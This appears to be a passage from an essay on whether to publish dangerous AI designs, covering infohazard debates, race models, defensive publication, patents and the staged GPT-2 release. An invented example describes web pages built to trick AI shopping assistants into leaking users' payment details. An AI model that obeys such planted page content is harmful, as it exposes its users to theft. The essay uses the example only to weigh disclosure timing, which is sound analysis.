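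A group can also make the opposite mistake and withhold a paper worth publishing. If any one of five reviewers can veto a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and a paper worth +1 would be vetoed 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should generally defer to the group, but they concede that history may not support this rule. Much of what we now recognise as progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession, arguing that loyalty, fear of punishment and the need for funding already hold people back, so another reason to conform would do more harm than good in most fields. A commenter there suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", in which people form their own opinions but combine them before doing anything important.

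Consulting others before publishing seems right for dangerous designs, where publication is hard to undo. But consulting people about a design means showing it to them. The figures above also apply only if people's errors are independent, so consultation helps less when everyone has read the same arguments and shares the same blind spots.

One funder of AI safety work asked 47 experienced people in 2023 whether paying for better measurements of what language models can do would do more harm than good. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought the project was good or leaned that way, one leaned against it, and four had no idea. A critic objected that the funder had chosen the respondents, had a lot of influence over funding in the field, and hadn't made the survey anonymous.

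The curse also limits what one person can achieve by staying silent. If four other people have the design in the example and each decides alone, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them publishes it anyway. An author who is the only one with the design doesn't have this problem, but it is hard to be sure of that. When an obvious-looking design has never appeared in print, several people may have withheld it, or several may have tried it and failed.

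### Would attackers or defenders gain more?

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication would help people cause harm with how much it would help others prevent it. An author can apply their framework by asking four questions:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? They might discover it themselves or learn it from each other.
2. What could attackers do with it? They have to come across the paper, understand it, and supply whatever it leaves out. Some defensive work helps them too, because a published detector gives them something to practise against.
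3. What would defenders learn? They may already know about the danger, or be better placed than attackers to discover it. Sounding the alarm adds little if there is only one way to misuse a technology and everybody can see it.
4. Does a defence exist, and can it spread? A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Sometimes one company can fix the problem for everyone, and sometimes millions of people have to change what they do.

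Defenders may also need different information from attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, but knowing how large a nuclear explosion would be does. An author might similarly tell defenders what an AI attack would do without explaining how to build it.

The framework was developed partly because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. In 2019, several teams that published text-generating programs argued that attackers would build their own anyway, that studying an attack helps defenders, and that secrecy gives little protection. Those arguments often work for software flaws, because the company responsible can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and the patch removes the flaw completely.

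Many misuses of AI exploit habits instead of code. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to give up. Software might detect fake voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and interrupting genuine ones with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. In tests of Grover, a program that writes fake news, the articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

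Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only the effects on security, so the wider benefits of publishing could still outweigh the harm. Their distinction between the two fields depends on what an attack exploits, not on whether it uses AI. If an AI agent breaks into computers through software flaws, defenders can patch those flaws, so the disclosure practices of computer security may suit that case quite well. But a patch helps only once people have installed it, and attackers exploited far more flaws in late 2026 than in 2025.

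### Should researchers keep quiet about almost everything?

Some AI safety researchers would withhold nearly all ideas about how AI works. They reason that making advanced AI safe is harder than making it, and that far more people and money go into making it. They also think that most insights help with both, and that the outcome depends on which is finished first. So they would share ideas only in private, with safety researchers they trust. They think repeating an idea that is already public can still do harm, because it brings the idea to more readers. They also don't think it helps to label an idea as dangerous, because people building AI would then know where to look.

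It matters whether a capability or the defence against it is developed first, but this doesn't always favour withholding a description. Publishing one shortens the period without a defence if it saves defenders more time than it saves builders. The case for broad silence therefore depends on the claim that publishing usually saves builders more time.

Opponents of withholding descriptions doubt that publishing them speeds up development. Most ideas in machine learning don't work, and busy researchers tend to ignore ideas published without results. Safety researchers can't make AI safe without thinking about how it works, and they think better when they can discuss their ideas with each other.

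Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who once favoured secrecy, argues in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) that people working on safety use the label "infohazard" far too freely. Millidge would accept it only with strong empirical evidence that an idea meets four conditions:

1. It advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
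2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. People in machine learning don't already know it.
4. There is no reason to expect it to help safety differently from capabilities, as when it has no bearing on safety at all.

Millidge objects to secrecy mainly because it cuts people off from feedback. Someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to share has little reason to test it or search the literature for it. Millidge has often heard people hint that they have an idea that could greatly advance AI, then learned that it had been public for years and hadn't worked very well. Negative results are hard to publish, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several PhD projects tried without success.

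The label also brings status, since it implies that somebody is brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check whether this is true. Leaders can use it to avoid explaining their decisions. And because researchers who build AI share their work freely, safety researchers fall further behind when they keep theirs secret. Millidge makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a completely new technique that makes training 100 times faster.

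One published objection to the test is that an idea can matter long before it works at scale. Early rockets would have compared badly with aeroplanes, and some of their components were useless until engineers had the others. If much more powerful AI comes from a new approach, the most important steps towards it may not improve today's systems. According to the same objection, the speaker also matters. Few people act on an unknown person's theory about the future of AI, but more might if a leader in the field presented it at NeurIPS. And if other researchers will probably publish an idea before AI becomes dangerous, its author can often wait and work on something else.

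No untested design can meet the second condition, because showing that a dangerous system works at scale means building it. Millidge is probably right about the typical case, though, as most untested designs fail and builders overlook many of the rest. A reasonable compromise would be for the author to assume that an idea is less novel and less powerful than it seems, check the literature, and show it to one or two competent people outside their own circle. That would catch most false alarms at little risk, and the author could then think harder about the few ideas that remain.

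### Sharing what AI can already do

There is a separate case for openness about systems that already exist. Evaluators can publish what these systems can do, where they fail, and sometimes how to get the best performance out of them. This may attract investment and show developers what to improve. But companies that underestimate their own models are likely to take too few precautions, and governments tend to react to capabilities they can see. Outsiders also learn more from published tests than developers do, because developers already use the models every day.

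Supporters add that progress made now may slow progress later by using up the easy improvements. Suppose publishing test results speeds up AI by ten days this year but slows it by five days in the years when AI is most dangerous. If a day then is worth twice as much to safety researchers as a day now, the two effects cancel out. If it is worth three times as much, publishing helps them overall. But the later slowdown might not happen. Early success could attract investors who stay, which would increase the speedup.

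In 2023 some supporters also thought that faster progress on AI agents might be good in itself, because agents at the time worked through steps that people could read. Critics expected developers to train agents to complete whole tasks, with less need for readable steps. Since then developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has reportedly used a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning unseen. The supporters' argument about agents therefore looks weaker, but the argument that people need to know what AI can do doesn't depend on it.

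Someone with a speculative design has no test results to share but can still warn people. Officials need to know what the capability would do, how soon it might arrive and how confident the person warning them is, but they rarely need to know how to build it. In biology, the people who could respond to a given threat are often few and easy to identify, so warning them privately can bring most of the benefit at much less risk. A private warning can also be made public later, while publication can't be undone.

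Private warnings have limits too. Millidge argues that a small trusted circle is unlikely to produce most of the ideas that AI safety needs, just as physics would have lost the patent clerk Einstein if a few professors had kept its theories to themselves. The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse. Programmers wrote a vast amount of software in languages that make certain security flaws easy to introduce, and replacing it now is very expensive, so a warning would have been far more useful before they wrote it. If companies are about to build something unsafe into systems that will last for decades, an author has a good reason to speak early.

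### Does openness make a race worse?

Developers who are racing each other may cut corners on safety, and publication can affect how close the race is. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom therefore distinguishes openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, which looks beneficial, from openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities, which could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives.

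Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to use a safety method that takes six months. It can do so and still finish first. If publishing its research has cut its lead to two months, it has to give up either the safety method or the lead.

Bostrom also argues that a single laboratory probably speeds up the field by publishing more of its basic research. He adds that a rule requiring every company to publish could speed the field up or slow it down, because companies may spend less on research that their rivals can copy immediately.

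It might seem that rivals would also race harder if they knew they were level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how predictable the race is. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its technology works without causing a disaster if it wins. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is its capability minus s. A number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning:

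chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

If m is zero, the winner is down to luck. If m is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins.

Suppose two states know they are equally capable, and the loser gets nothing. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning without a disaster. One considers cutting its safety to 0.8, which would give it a lead of 0.2.

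| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after the cut | Chance of winning without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% |
| 20 | 98% | 79% |

In the first row, cutting safety makes a state worse off, so neither state does it, although both know that the race is close. In the second row, cutting safety makes the state better off, and the other state has the same reason to cut. Their formula, applied to this example, gives full safety for both states when m is 2 or less, and safety of 2/m when m is higher. At m = 20, safety falls to 0.1, and the winner causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

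Public knowledge of capabilities can also make a race less intense, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their plain-language summary, they caution against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

One reason for caution is that people who are losing may not give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. If governments or companies behave the same way, news of a rival's large lead might not calm them.

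The result also concerns news about capabilities, not designs. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when builders must search through a wide range of ideas, and high when a technology is a variation on an existing one. Publishing a working design could therefore make an uncertain race decisive, as well as help the laggard catch up. Announcing a capability without the method carries less of that risk, though it may still encourage a rival to keep searching.

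Some openness could help developers stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that face a high risk of a shared disaster and would stop if, and only if, their rivals stopped too. When they can't see clearly what the others are doing, the race becomes a war of attrition. Disclosing whether a project is still running would help, and it doesn't require publishing the design. But companies may not volunteer this information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to make developers more secretive, which would also make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

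### Two invented designs

Suppose a researcher designs a program that writes web pages to trick AI shopping assistants into revealing their users' payment details. Three companies run nearly all such assistants, and each could fix the weakness centrally in four weeks. Attackers would think of the design on their own in a year, but could build it within two weeks of reading about it. If attackers thought of it on their own, the companies would take eight weeks to notice the thefts and four more to fix the weakness.

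| What the researcher does | Attacks begin | Fix is ready | Weeks of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Week 2 | Week 4 | 2 |
| Says nothing | Week 52 | Week 64 | 12 |
| Tells the companies, then publishes after the fix | – | Week 4 | 0 |

The best choice is the short delay that computer security researchers already use, because three companies can protect almost everyone within four weeks. The delay works as long as attackers don't find the weakness during that time. Publishing at once makes the attacks start 50 weeks earlier, yet it still causes less harm than permanent silence.

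Suppose the design is for an agent that makes friends with thousands of lonely people at once, over many months, and then talks them out of their savings. Nobody has a good defence. Banks can question large transfers, but victims insist that they trust their friend, and detecting the agent would mean monitoring private conversations. Criminals would think of the design themselves in three years, but if they read about it, they could build it within six months.

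Publishing this design would add two and a half years of fraud and barely help banks, which could question suspicious transfers without knowing how the agent works. The researcher should withhold the details because no defence depends on them. If criminals were already using such an agent, publishing the design would not add those years of fraud, so the researcher might as well publish it in case somebody found a defence.

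The researcher could still warn banks in general terms. Suppose the warning leaked and led criminals to the idea three months sooner. The warning would then be worth giving only if it helped the banks prevent more fraud than the criminals' earlier start would add.

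## Does defensive publication hold a technology back?

An author who publishes a dangerous design might hope that publication will at least discourage companies from developing it, because nobody can patent what is already public. Companies use this rule against competitors through defensive publication, which means publishing an invention so that nobody else can patent it. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 in-depth interviews, including with most of the industrial companies in Germany's main stock index, and found that 70% of the companies in their sample published defensively, for up to a third of their inventions.

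Defensive publication prevents other people from patenting an idea, but unlike a patent, it gives no one the right to forbid its use. Anyone can build what the publication describes unless an older patent covers it. Publishing can therefore hold a technology back only if the people who would have built it need a patent to make the work worthwhile.

### How a publication blocks a patent

An invention must be new and non-obvious to qualify for a patent. *Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) explains how a rival's publication can defeat either requirement. An invention is no longer new if an earlier publication describes the same thing in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. A publication that describes something less advanced can still make the invention obvious, alone or in combination with other prior art. Suppose company A has designed a chip 10% faster than the best one on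 the market, which would normally earn a patent. If company B publishes a design 5% faster than the best one on the market, A's chip may no longer be enough of an improvement to qualify.

The date of publication matters, and the rules differ between countries. Since March 2013 the United States has given the patent to the first inventor to file an application. Before that it went to the first to invent, and companies could use laboratory notebooks to prove when they had invented something. US inventors also have a one-year grace period, so they can publish an invention and still patent it if they file within a year. According to Mondaq's *First to Invent, First to File or First to Disclose*, legislators kept this period to suit research institutions, whose staff have to publish. Europe has no general grace period, so inventors who publish before filing normally lose the right to a European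 patent immediately.

Suppose a company thinks of a design in January 2027 and records it in a notebook. A researcher who has never heard of the company's work publishes an enabling description of the same design on 1 March 2027.

| Company files on | US, current rule | Europe | US, rule before 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Can get a patent | Can get a patent | Can get a patent |
| 1 April 2027 | Blocked | Blocked | Can get a patent, using the notebook |
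| 1 April 2028 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, because it filed over a year after publication |

The researcher can still apply for a US patent until 1 March 2028, but can no longer get a European one. Parchomovsky points out that inventors can use the grace period to publish first, so that no rival can block them, and then file. So a company that reads about a new design can't be sure it may use the design in the United States. The author has up to 12 months to file, and the application can then stay secret for another 18, so the doubt can last two and a half years.

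### Do builders need the patent?

*Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) models two opposing effects of a publication on a rival's research. The rival can use the published knowledge, which makes its research cheaper. But the rival is also less likely to get a patent for what it invents, so success is worth less to it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A firm will earn $20 million if it succeeds and gets a patent, $8 million if it succeeds without one, and nothing if it fails. Before publication, it has an 80% chance of getting a patent on a successful invention, so success is worth $17.6 million on average. After publication, that chance is 20%, and success is worth $10.4 million. Suppose it costs $20f² million to achieve a probability of success f. The firm will increase its spending until raising f slightly further would cost as much as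 it adds to expected earnings, which happens when f equals the average value of success divided by $40 million. A second firm doesn't use patents, so success is worth $8 million to it both before and after publication.

| | Chance of success if the firm relies on patents | Chance of success if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | 44% | 20% |
| Publication saves no research costs | 26% | 20% |
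| Publication saves 25% | 35% | 27% |
| Publication saves 50% | 52% | 40% |

Publication makes the first firm try harder only if it cuts research costs by more than about 41%, while any saving is enough to make the second firm try harder. If each firm's chance of success were a yearly chance, a 25% saving would delay the first firm's success by about seven months on average and bring the second's forward by 15 months.

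Several leading AI companies look more like the second firm, since they file few or no patents. They can make money from a new capability by keeping the method secret or by being first to sell it. Ponce also suggests that in software, disclosure greatly reduces the cost of later inventions while doing little to stop people from patenting them. Drugs are different because a company has to pay for expensive trials, and competitors can then copy the molecule. Publishing the structure of a promising drug could delay it by years if nobody will pay for the trials without a patent.

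Publication can also speed up work by preventing a patent that would have hindered it. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) reports that companies that lose a patent race do less follow-on work and have to invent around the winner's patent. *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question* puts the number of patents in force worldwide at more than 10 million. With so many, companies may reasonably decide that checking them all costs too much, and some abandon projects as a result. A defensive publication removes one possible obstacle, but it does nothing about existing patents.

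### Publishing in the middle of a race

Parchomovsky used a dice game to show why a company that is losing a patent race might publish. Two companies compete to make a drug. Each pays $1 to roll a die that shows either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and can then pay another $1 to roll again. The total represents progress beyond the prior art, and a patent requires at least 6, so a company needs two 4s. The patent is worth $20. A company that has reached 5 can't patent anything, but it can publish its results, which adds them to the prior art and prevents a rival that has reached 8 from getting the patent. The two companies then share the market and earn $8 each.

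| | Publication not allowed | Publication allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody gets a patent | 44% | 19% |
| Chance that a company publishes to block one | – | 25% |
| Chance of neither | 56% | 56% |
| Total research spending | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Average profit per company | $2.88 | $2.13 |

The companies spend more on research when they can publish, because a company that starts badly has a reason to keep going. But their profits fall, so fewer companies might enter such races. When Parchomovsky gave one company a better die, publication cut the stronger company's profit by about a third and raised the weaker one's by almost 5%.

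Whether a company that is behind should publish depends on its chance of catching up. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, found that it gains from publishing if

v > p × (1 − α) × x

Here x is the value of the full patent, α is the share of that value that would remain after publication, p is the company's chance of overtaking the leader, and v is what the company could earn from the part that publication makes unpatentable. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, publication would destroy 40% of that, and the company could earn $5 million from the unpatentable part. It should publish if its chance of overtaking the leader is below 12.5%. Above that, its expected loss from reducing the value of a patent it might win would be more than $5 million.

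Lichtman and colleagues doubted that companies would often be in this position. Under the rules at the time, a leader who had already thought of the invention usually had a year to file for a patent after the other company published. The 2013 change removed most of that protection.

A company that is ahead may also want to publish. Lichtman and colleagues argue that publishing can discourage rivals by showing how far ahead the company is and by making the remaining patent less valuable. If the rivals drop out, the leader is less likely to lose, even though it has given away some of its research. If they stay in, the race may get longer. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, show that a company may publish to prolong the race even if it wants the patent itself, because everyone then needs a better invention to qualify. In Bar's model (*Defensive Publications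 in an R&D Race*, 2006), companies publish when they are behind and a rival is close to winning. This sets both back and gives the one behind time to catch up.

A longer patent race doesn't necessarily delay the technology. In the chip example, B's publication means that A needs a chip about 15% faster than the old one to get a patent, which could take another year. Meanwhile, any manufacturer can make the 5% faster chip, and A can sell the 10% faster one without a patent. Counterfactual acceleration depends on when somebody can build the technology, but the models measure when somebody wins the patent.

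Some of these publications may never appear, because a company that is behind can threaten to publish and then accept a cheap licence from the leader instead. Parchomovsky thought such deals would be rare because leaders couldn't tell real threats from empty ones. Lichtman and colleagues were less sure, since the company could show the leader the finished article. If the leader agrees to a deal, the public doesn't learn about the invention until the patent appears.

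*Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) uses the 2013 change to test whether companies behave as the models predict. It covers 821 US-listed companies. After the change, these companies published about 2.5% more scientific papers in fields where they were behind, relative to their other fields. IBM, for example, counts as behind in aircraft because only 0.004% of its patents are in that field. The patent office also rejected more applications from the companies' rivals for being obvious or not new.

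The second result suggests that publishing worked, but the effect on public knowledge was small. The companies each published about 38 papers a year, so a 2.5% increase is less than one extra paper a year per company. Valentine and colleagues also didn't measure whether the technologies arrived sooner or later.

### Experiments that nobody ran

Patents contain many speculative descriptions. US law lets inventors include experiments they have not carried out, called prophetic examples, as long as they don't describe them in the past tense. One patent describes a fictional 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour is smaller after he takes a plant extract for three years. Real experiments had found the extract to be extremely toxic.

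Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, used the rule about tenses to search 2.2 million US patents and applications in chemistry and biology. At least 17% of the 12.3 million examples in them were prophetic. Freilich argues that these examples can deter later inventors even after the patent has lapsed. Suppose a company describes an untested drug in a 2027 patent, never makes it, and abandons the patent in 2031. Another company that gets the drug to work in 2035 may be unable to patent it, because the old description is still prior art. A prophetic example has to be enabling to show that a later invention isn't new, but it doesn't have to be enabling to show that the invention is obvious. Examples in granted patents are also presumed to work, so a later inventor may have to prove in court that one doesn't.

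Publishing speculative ideas defensively could plausibly slow a technology down, but the evidence for this is indirect. Inventors often abandon patents that contain prophetic examples, which suggests that they aren't developing the ideas. That doesn't show that anyone else wanted to develop them and gave up.

There is better evidence that prophetic examples mislead scientists. Freilich examined 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and had been cited in scientific publications for a specific claim. In 99 cases, the citation didn't indicate that the experiment was imaginary. In terms of the five levels of concreteness, these readers mistook a design for proof that it worked. Someone who believes that a method has already worked is more likely to build on it, though a wrong citation doesn't prove that a scientist wasted time in the laboratory.

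Inventors can protect their ideas without causing this confusion. For *Science Fiction* (2019), Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 people who write patent applications. Those who used prophetic examples said the examples helped to cover variations the inventor had no time or money to test. They agreed that clearly labelled predictions would protect an invention equally well, though several said that unlabelled ones could impress investors. Freilich and Ouellette recommend a label such as "hypothetical experiment". A similar label on speculative AI designs would make readers less likely to mistake an untested idea for an existence proof.

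### Prior art written by machines

Software can now write speculative descriptions in bulk. In 2016 the artist and engineer Alexander Reben started All Prior Art, which recombined text from existing patents into millions of descriptions of possible inventions and published them online. Much of the output was nonsense, but current language models can write descriptions that make sense. Somebody could use these models to publish descriptions of every small variation on a rival's technology.

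Neither US nor European patent law requires prior art to have a human author. In April 2024 the US patent office asked the public whether it should treat AI-generated disclosures differently, and whether their volume could unfairly block patents. The ordinary tests for prior art already exclude some of this material. A document counts only if the public can find it. Parchomovsky describes a US court that accepted a thesis because a library had indexed it, and another court that rejected a thesis that was catalogued but not indexed. A huge file that nobody can search might fail for the same reason. To prevent a later invention from counting as new, a description must also be enabling, but examiners can assume that it is unless the applicant shows otherwise.

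Bulk disclosure may be the type of publication most likely to slow a technology down, because it can block patents without helping developers much. Suppose someone publishes a list of a million molecules, ten of which would make good drugs. A company still has to find those ten, and may then be unable to patent the molecule it has spent years testing. It might patent the medical use instead, but that usually gives weaker protection. A similar list of AI designs would probably do little to slow development or speed it up. AI developers don't need the patents, and if they have agents that can test thousands of ideas cheaply, those agents can probably write the list too.

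### Patenting a dangerous method to control it

Someone who wants to restrict the use of a design could patent it instead of publishing it defensively, because a patent owner can refuse permission or attach conditions. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, has attached conditions to licences for its patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR. Its 2016 licence to the seed company Monsanto prohibited gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and the production of sterile seeds. Its licence to the drug developer Editas excludes editing human embryos.

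These conditions can work well on large companies, which have money to lose and can't easily hide what they sell. They are weaker in other cases:

- A patent normally expires 20 years after filing. If the method becomes more dangerous as other technology improves, protection may end when it is needed most.
- A patent applies only in the country that granted it. The owner has to apply and pay in each country, and builders can move to one that the owner left out.
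- Governments can often use a patented invention without permission. In the United States, the owner can sue the federal government for compensation but can't make it stop.
- The owner has to know about an infringement before going to court. A company that uses a patented training method inside its own data centre may leave no sign of it in the finished model.

Criminals have no reason to respect a patent. The Broad's conditions also did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who worked largely in secret and announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

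Cost is another problem for a lone researcher. Valentine and colleagues cite estimates that a US patent costs over $50,000 on average and that taking a patent case to trial costs from $700,000 to $4 million.

The biggest drawback of patenting a dangerous design is that the patent office publishes the application. This gives everyone the instructions, and the patent holder gets only the right to sue some of the people who follow them. Leo Szilard, who applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, avoided this by later assigning it to the British navy so that it would stay secret. The government didn't publish it until 1949. But this kept only Szilard's own description out of print, and other physicists still discovered fission and the neutrons it releases.

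A patent therefore makes most sense when the method is about to become public anyway and only a few large companies could use it. The researcher would have to file before publishing or, in the United States, within a year afterward, because a defensive publication eventually prevents the author, as well as everyone else, from patenting the method.

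## Which disclosure rules have been tried in AI?

Since patents give an author little control over a dangerous method, AI developers have mostly made their own rules about what to publish. These rules differ in what they withhold, from whom and for how long, and in who decides. Most rules in AI bind only the organisation that adopts them, whereas wartime secrecy orders could cover any American inventor who applied for a patent.

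### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could sometimes write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

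OpenAI therefore published a much smaller model and a paper on the method, but kept the full model, the training code and the dataset from the public. On the scale of concreteness, it disclosed levels one to three and withheld most of levels four and five. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that everyone else would have more time to discuss the consequences.

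In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, which means releasing a system or its details in steps and watching for misuse between them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timetable.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Paper on the method |
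| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample text from all four sizes, part of the training data, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, a model contract for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector |

OpenAI alone decided when to take each step. It also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, after long negotiations with each. Under its standard contract, a partner had to report on its work every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

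Other researchers disagreed about the decision. According to MIT Technology Review, some called it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

### Two students' attempts, and Grover

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to rebuild the full model from the paper. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy describes about 200 hours of work, €600–800 of personal spending and a week of training on computers Google lent for free. Leahy planned to release the result on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, mainly to support the principle that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns.

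The model also turned out to be poor. On a standard test of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109 (lower is better). In an *Addendum*, Leahy blames differences in the training setup, some of which OpenAI's paper hadn't specified, and doubts that the model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2.

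In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a more successful replication, a model the same size as the full GPT-2 with similar perplexity on most tests. They had no earlier experience with language models, and they tried several times to get details from OpenAI without success. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of the computing at about $50,000. Google again provided the computing.

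The Brown students worked from the paper and adapted the working code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, keeping most of its training settings. Leahy had only the design. Two attempts by different people prove little, but the difference suggests that the details OpenAI withheld held outsiders back until another group published equivalent ones.

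Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, had argued for openness in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). Grover could write fake news articles and was also the best available detector of them, recognising its own articles with 92–97% accuracy. Zellers thought the model was too weak and too hard to control to do much damage, and that a serious adversary could easily train a larger one, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train. He argued that keeping it private would mainly have hurt people working on defences.

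Even so, the Grover team released its models in stages. It published the code and the smaller versions, but at first gave the largest only to research teams that applied. More than 30 teams received it. The Grover team stopped requiring applications in September. Zellers found it slow to check each applicant and disliked that the team had made up the rules by itself.

OpenAI counted the Grover team among those who had followed its cautious example, yet Grover's code made it much easier to copy GPT-2. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the Grover team published its own work, not OpenAI's. How long a laboratory can withhold its work depends on the most open group with similar work.

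### What GPT-2 can tell us about delay

OpenAI kept the full model from the public for almost nine months, but the Brown release gave the public a comparable model after about six. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had privately replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters.

Withholding the weights therefore did little or nothing to delay larger models, because the groups able to build them could train their own weights and already had the paper. We can't tell from this episode whether the paper itself sped them up, because OpenAI published it on the first day. Solaiman and colleagues say that before the announcement, OpenAI didn't know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. Afterwards, it also struggled to find out how far most replications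 had got.

The episode also doesn't show that the delay prevented harm. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI staff had watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam, but nobody writing code for it, and the people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this talk to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning itself may have prompted some interest in misuse. They also note that they couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

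This lack of misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never much use to spammers. The second seems more likely, since spammers also made no visible use of the half-size version, which was nearly as convincing. People in a Cornell study rated the credibility of its text at 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model.

Defenders did learn about misuse and detection in the meantime. One partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too low to rely on by itself. If 1% of articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 84% of the articles it flagged would have been written by people.

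The dataset is a clearer example of how withholding can backfire. OpenAI didn't release it, so the Brown students built a substitute and gave it away. In 2023 people were still downloading the substitute nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Falling costs would soon have ended the delay anyway. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. That is 1/2,500 of the Brown students' estimate. Willison also quotes Jack Clark, who worked on the original decision at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Clark thinks people often foresee AI risks correctly but are poor at judging when the risks will arrive and how severe they will be.

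A staged release can also fail much faster. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper estimates that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

### Secrecy by default

In November 2018, three months before GPT-2, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, adopted a much broader rule. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* calls it "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

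MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make it easier to understand how to make advanced AI safe. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote that nobody could tell in advance which of these concepts would also help people build more powerful AI. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in calculations. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't classify a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of programs that can.

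Another reason was that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole lines of thought in case these turned out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new rule, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about its risks only if they wanted to publish it. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research.

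Soares accepted that the rule would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere on the same problems and called this "a real cost". When Axios reported the change in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, said it was useful for somebody to try such a policy because others could learn from the consequences.

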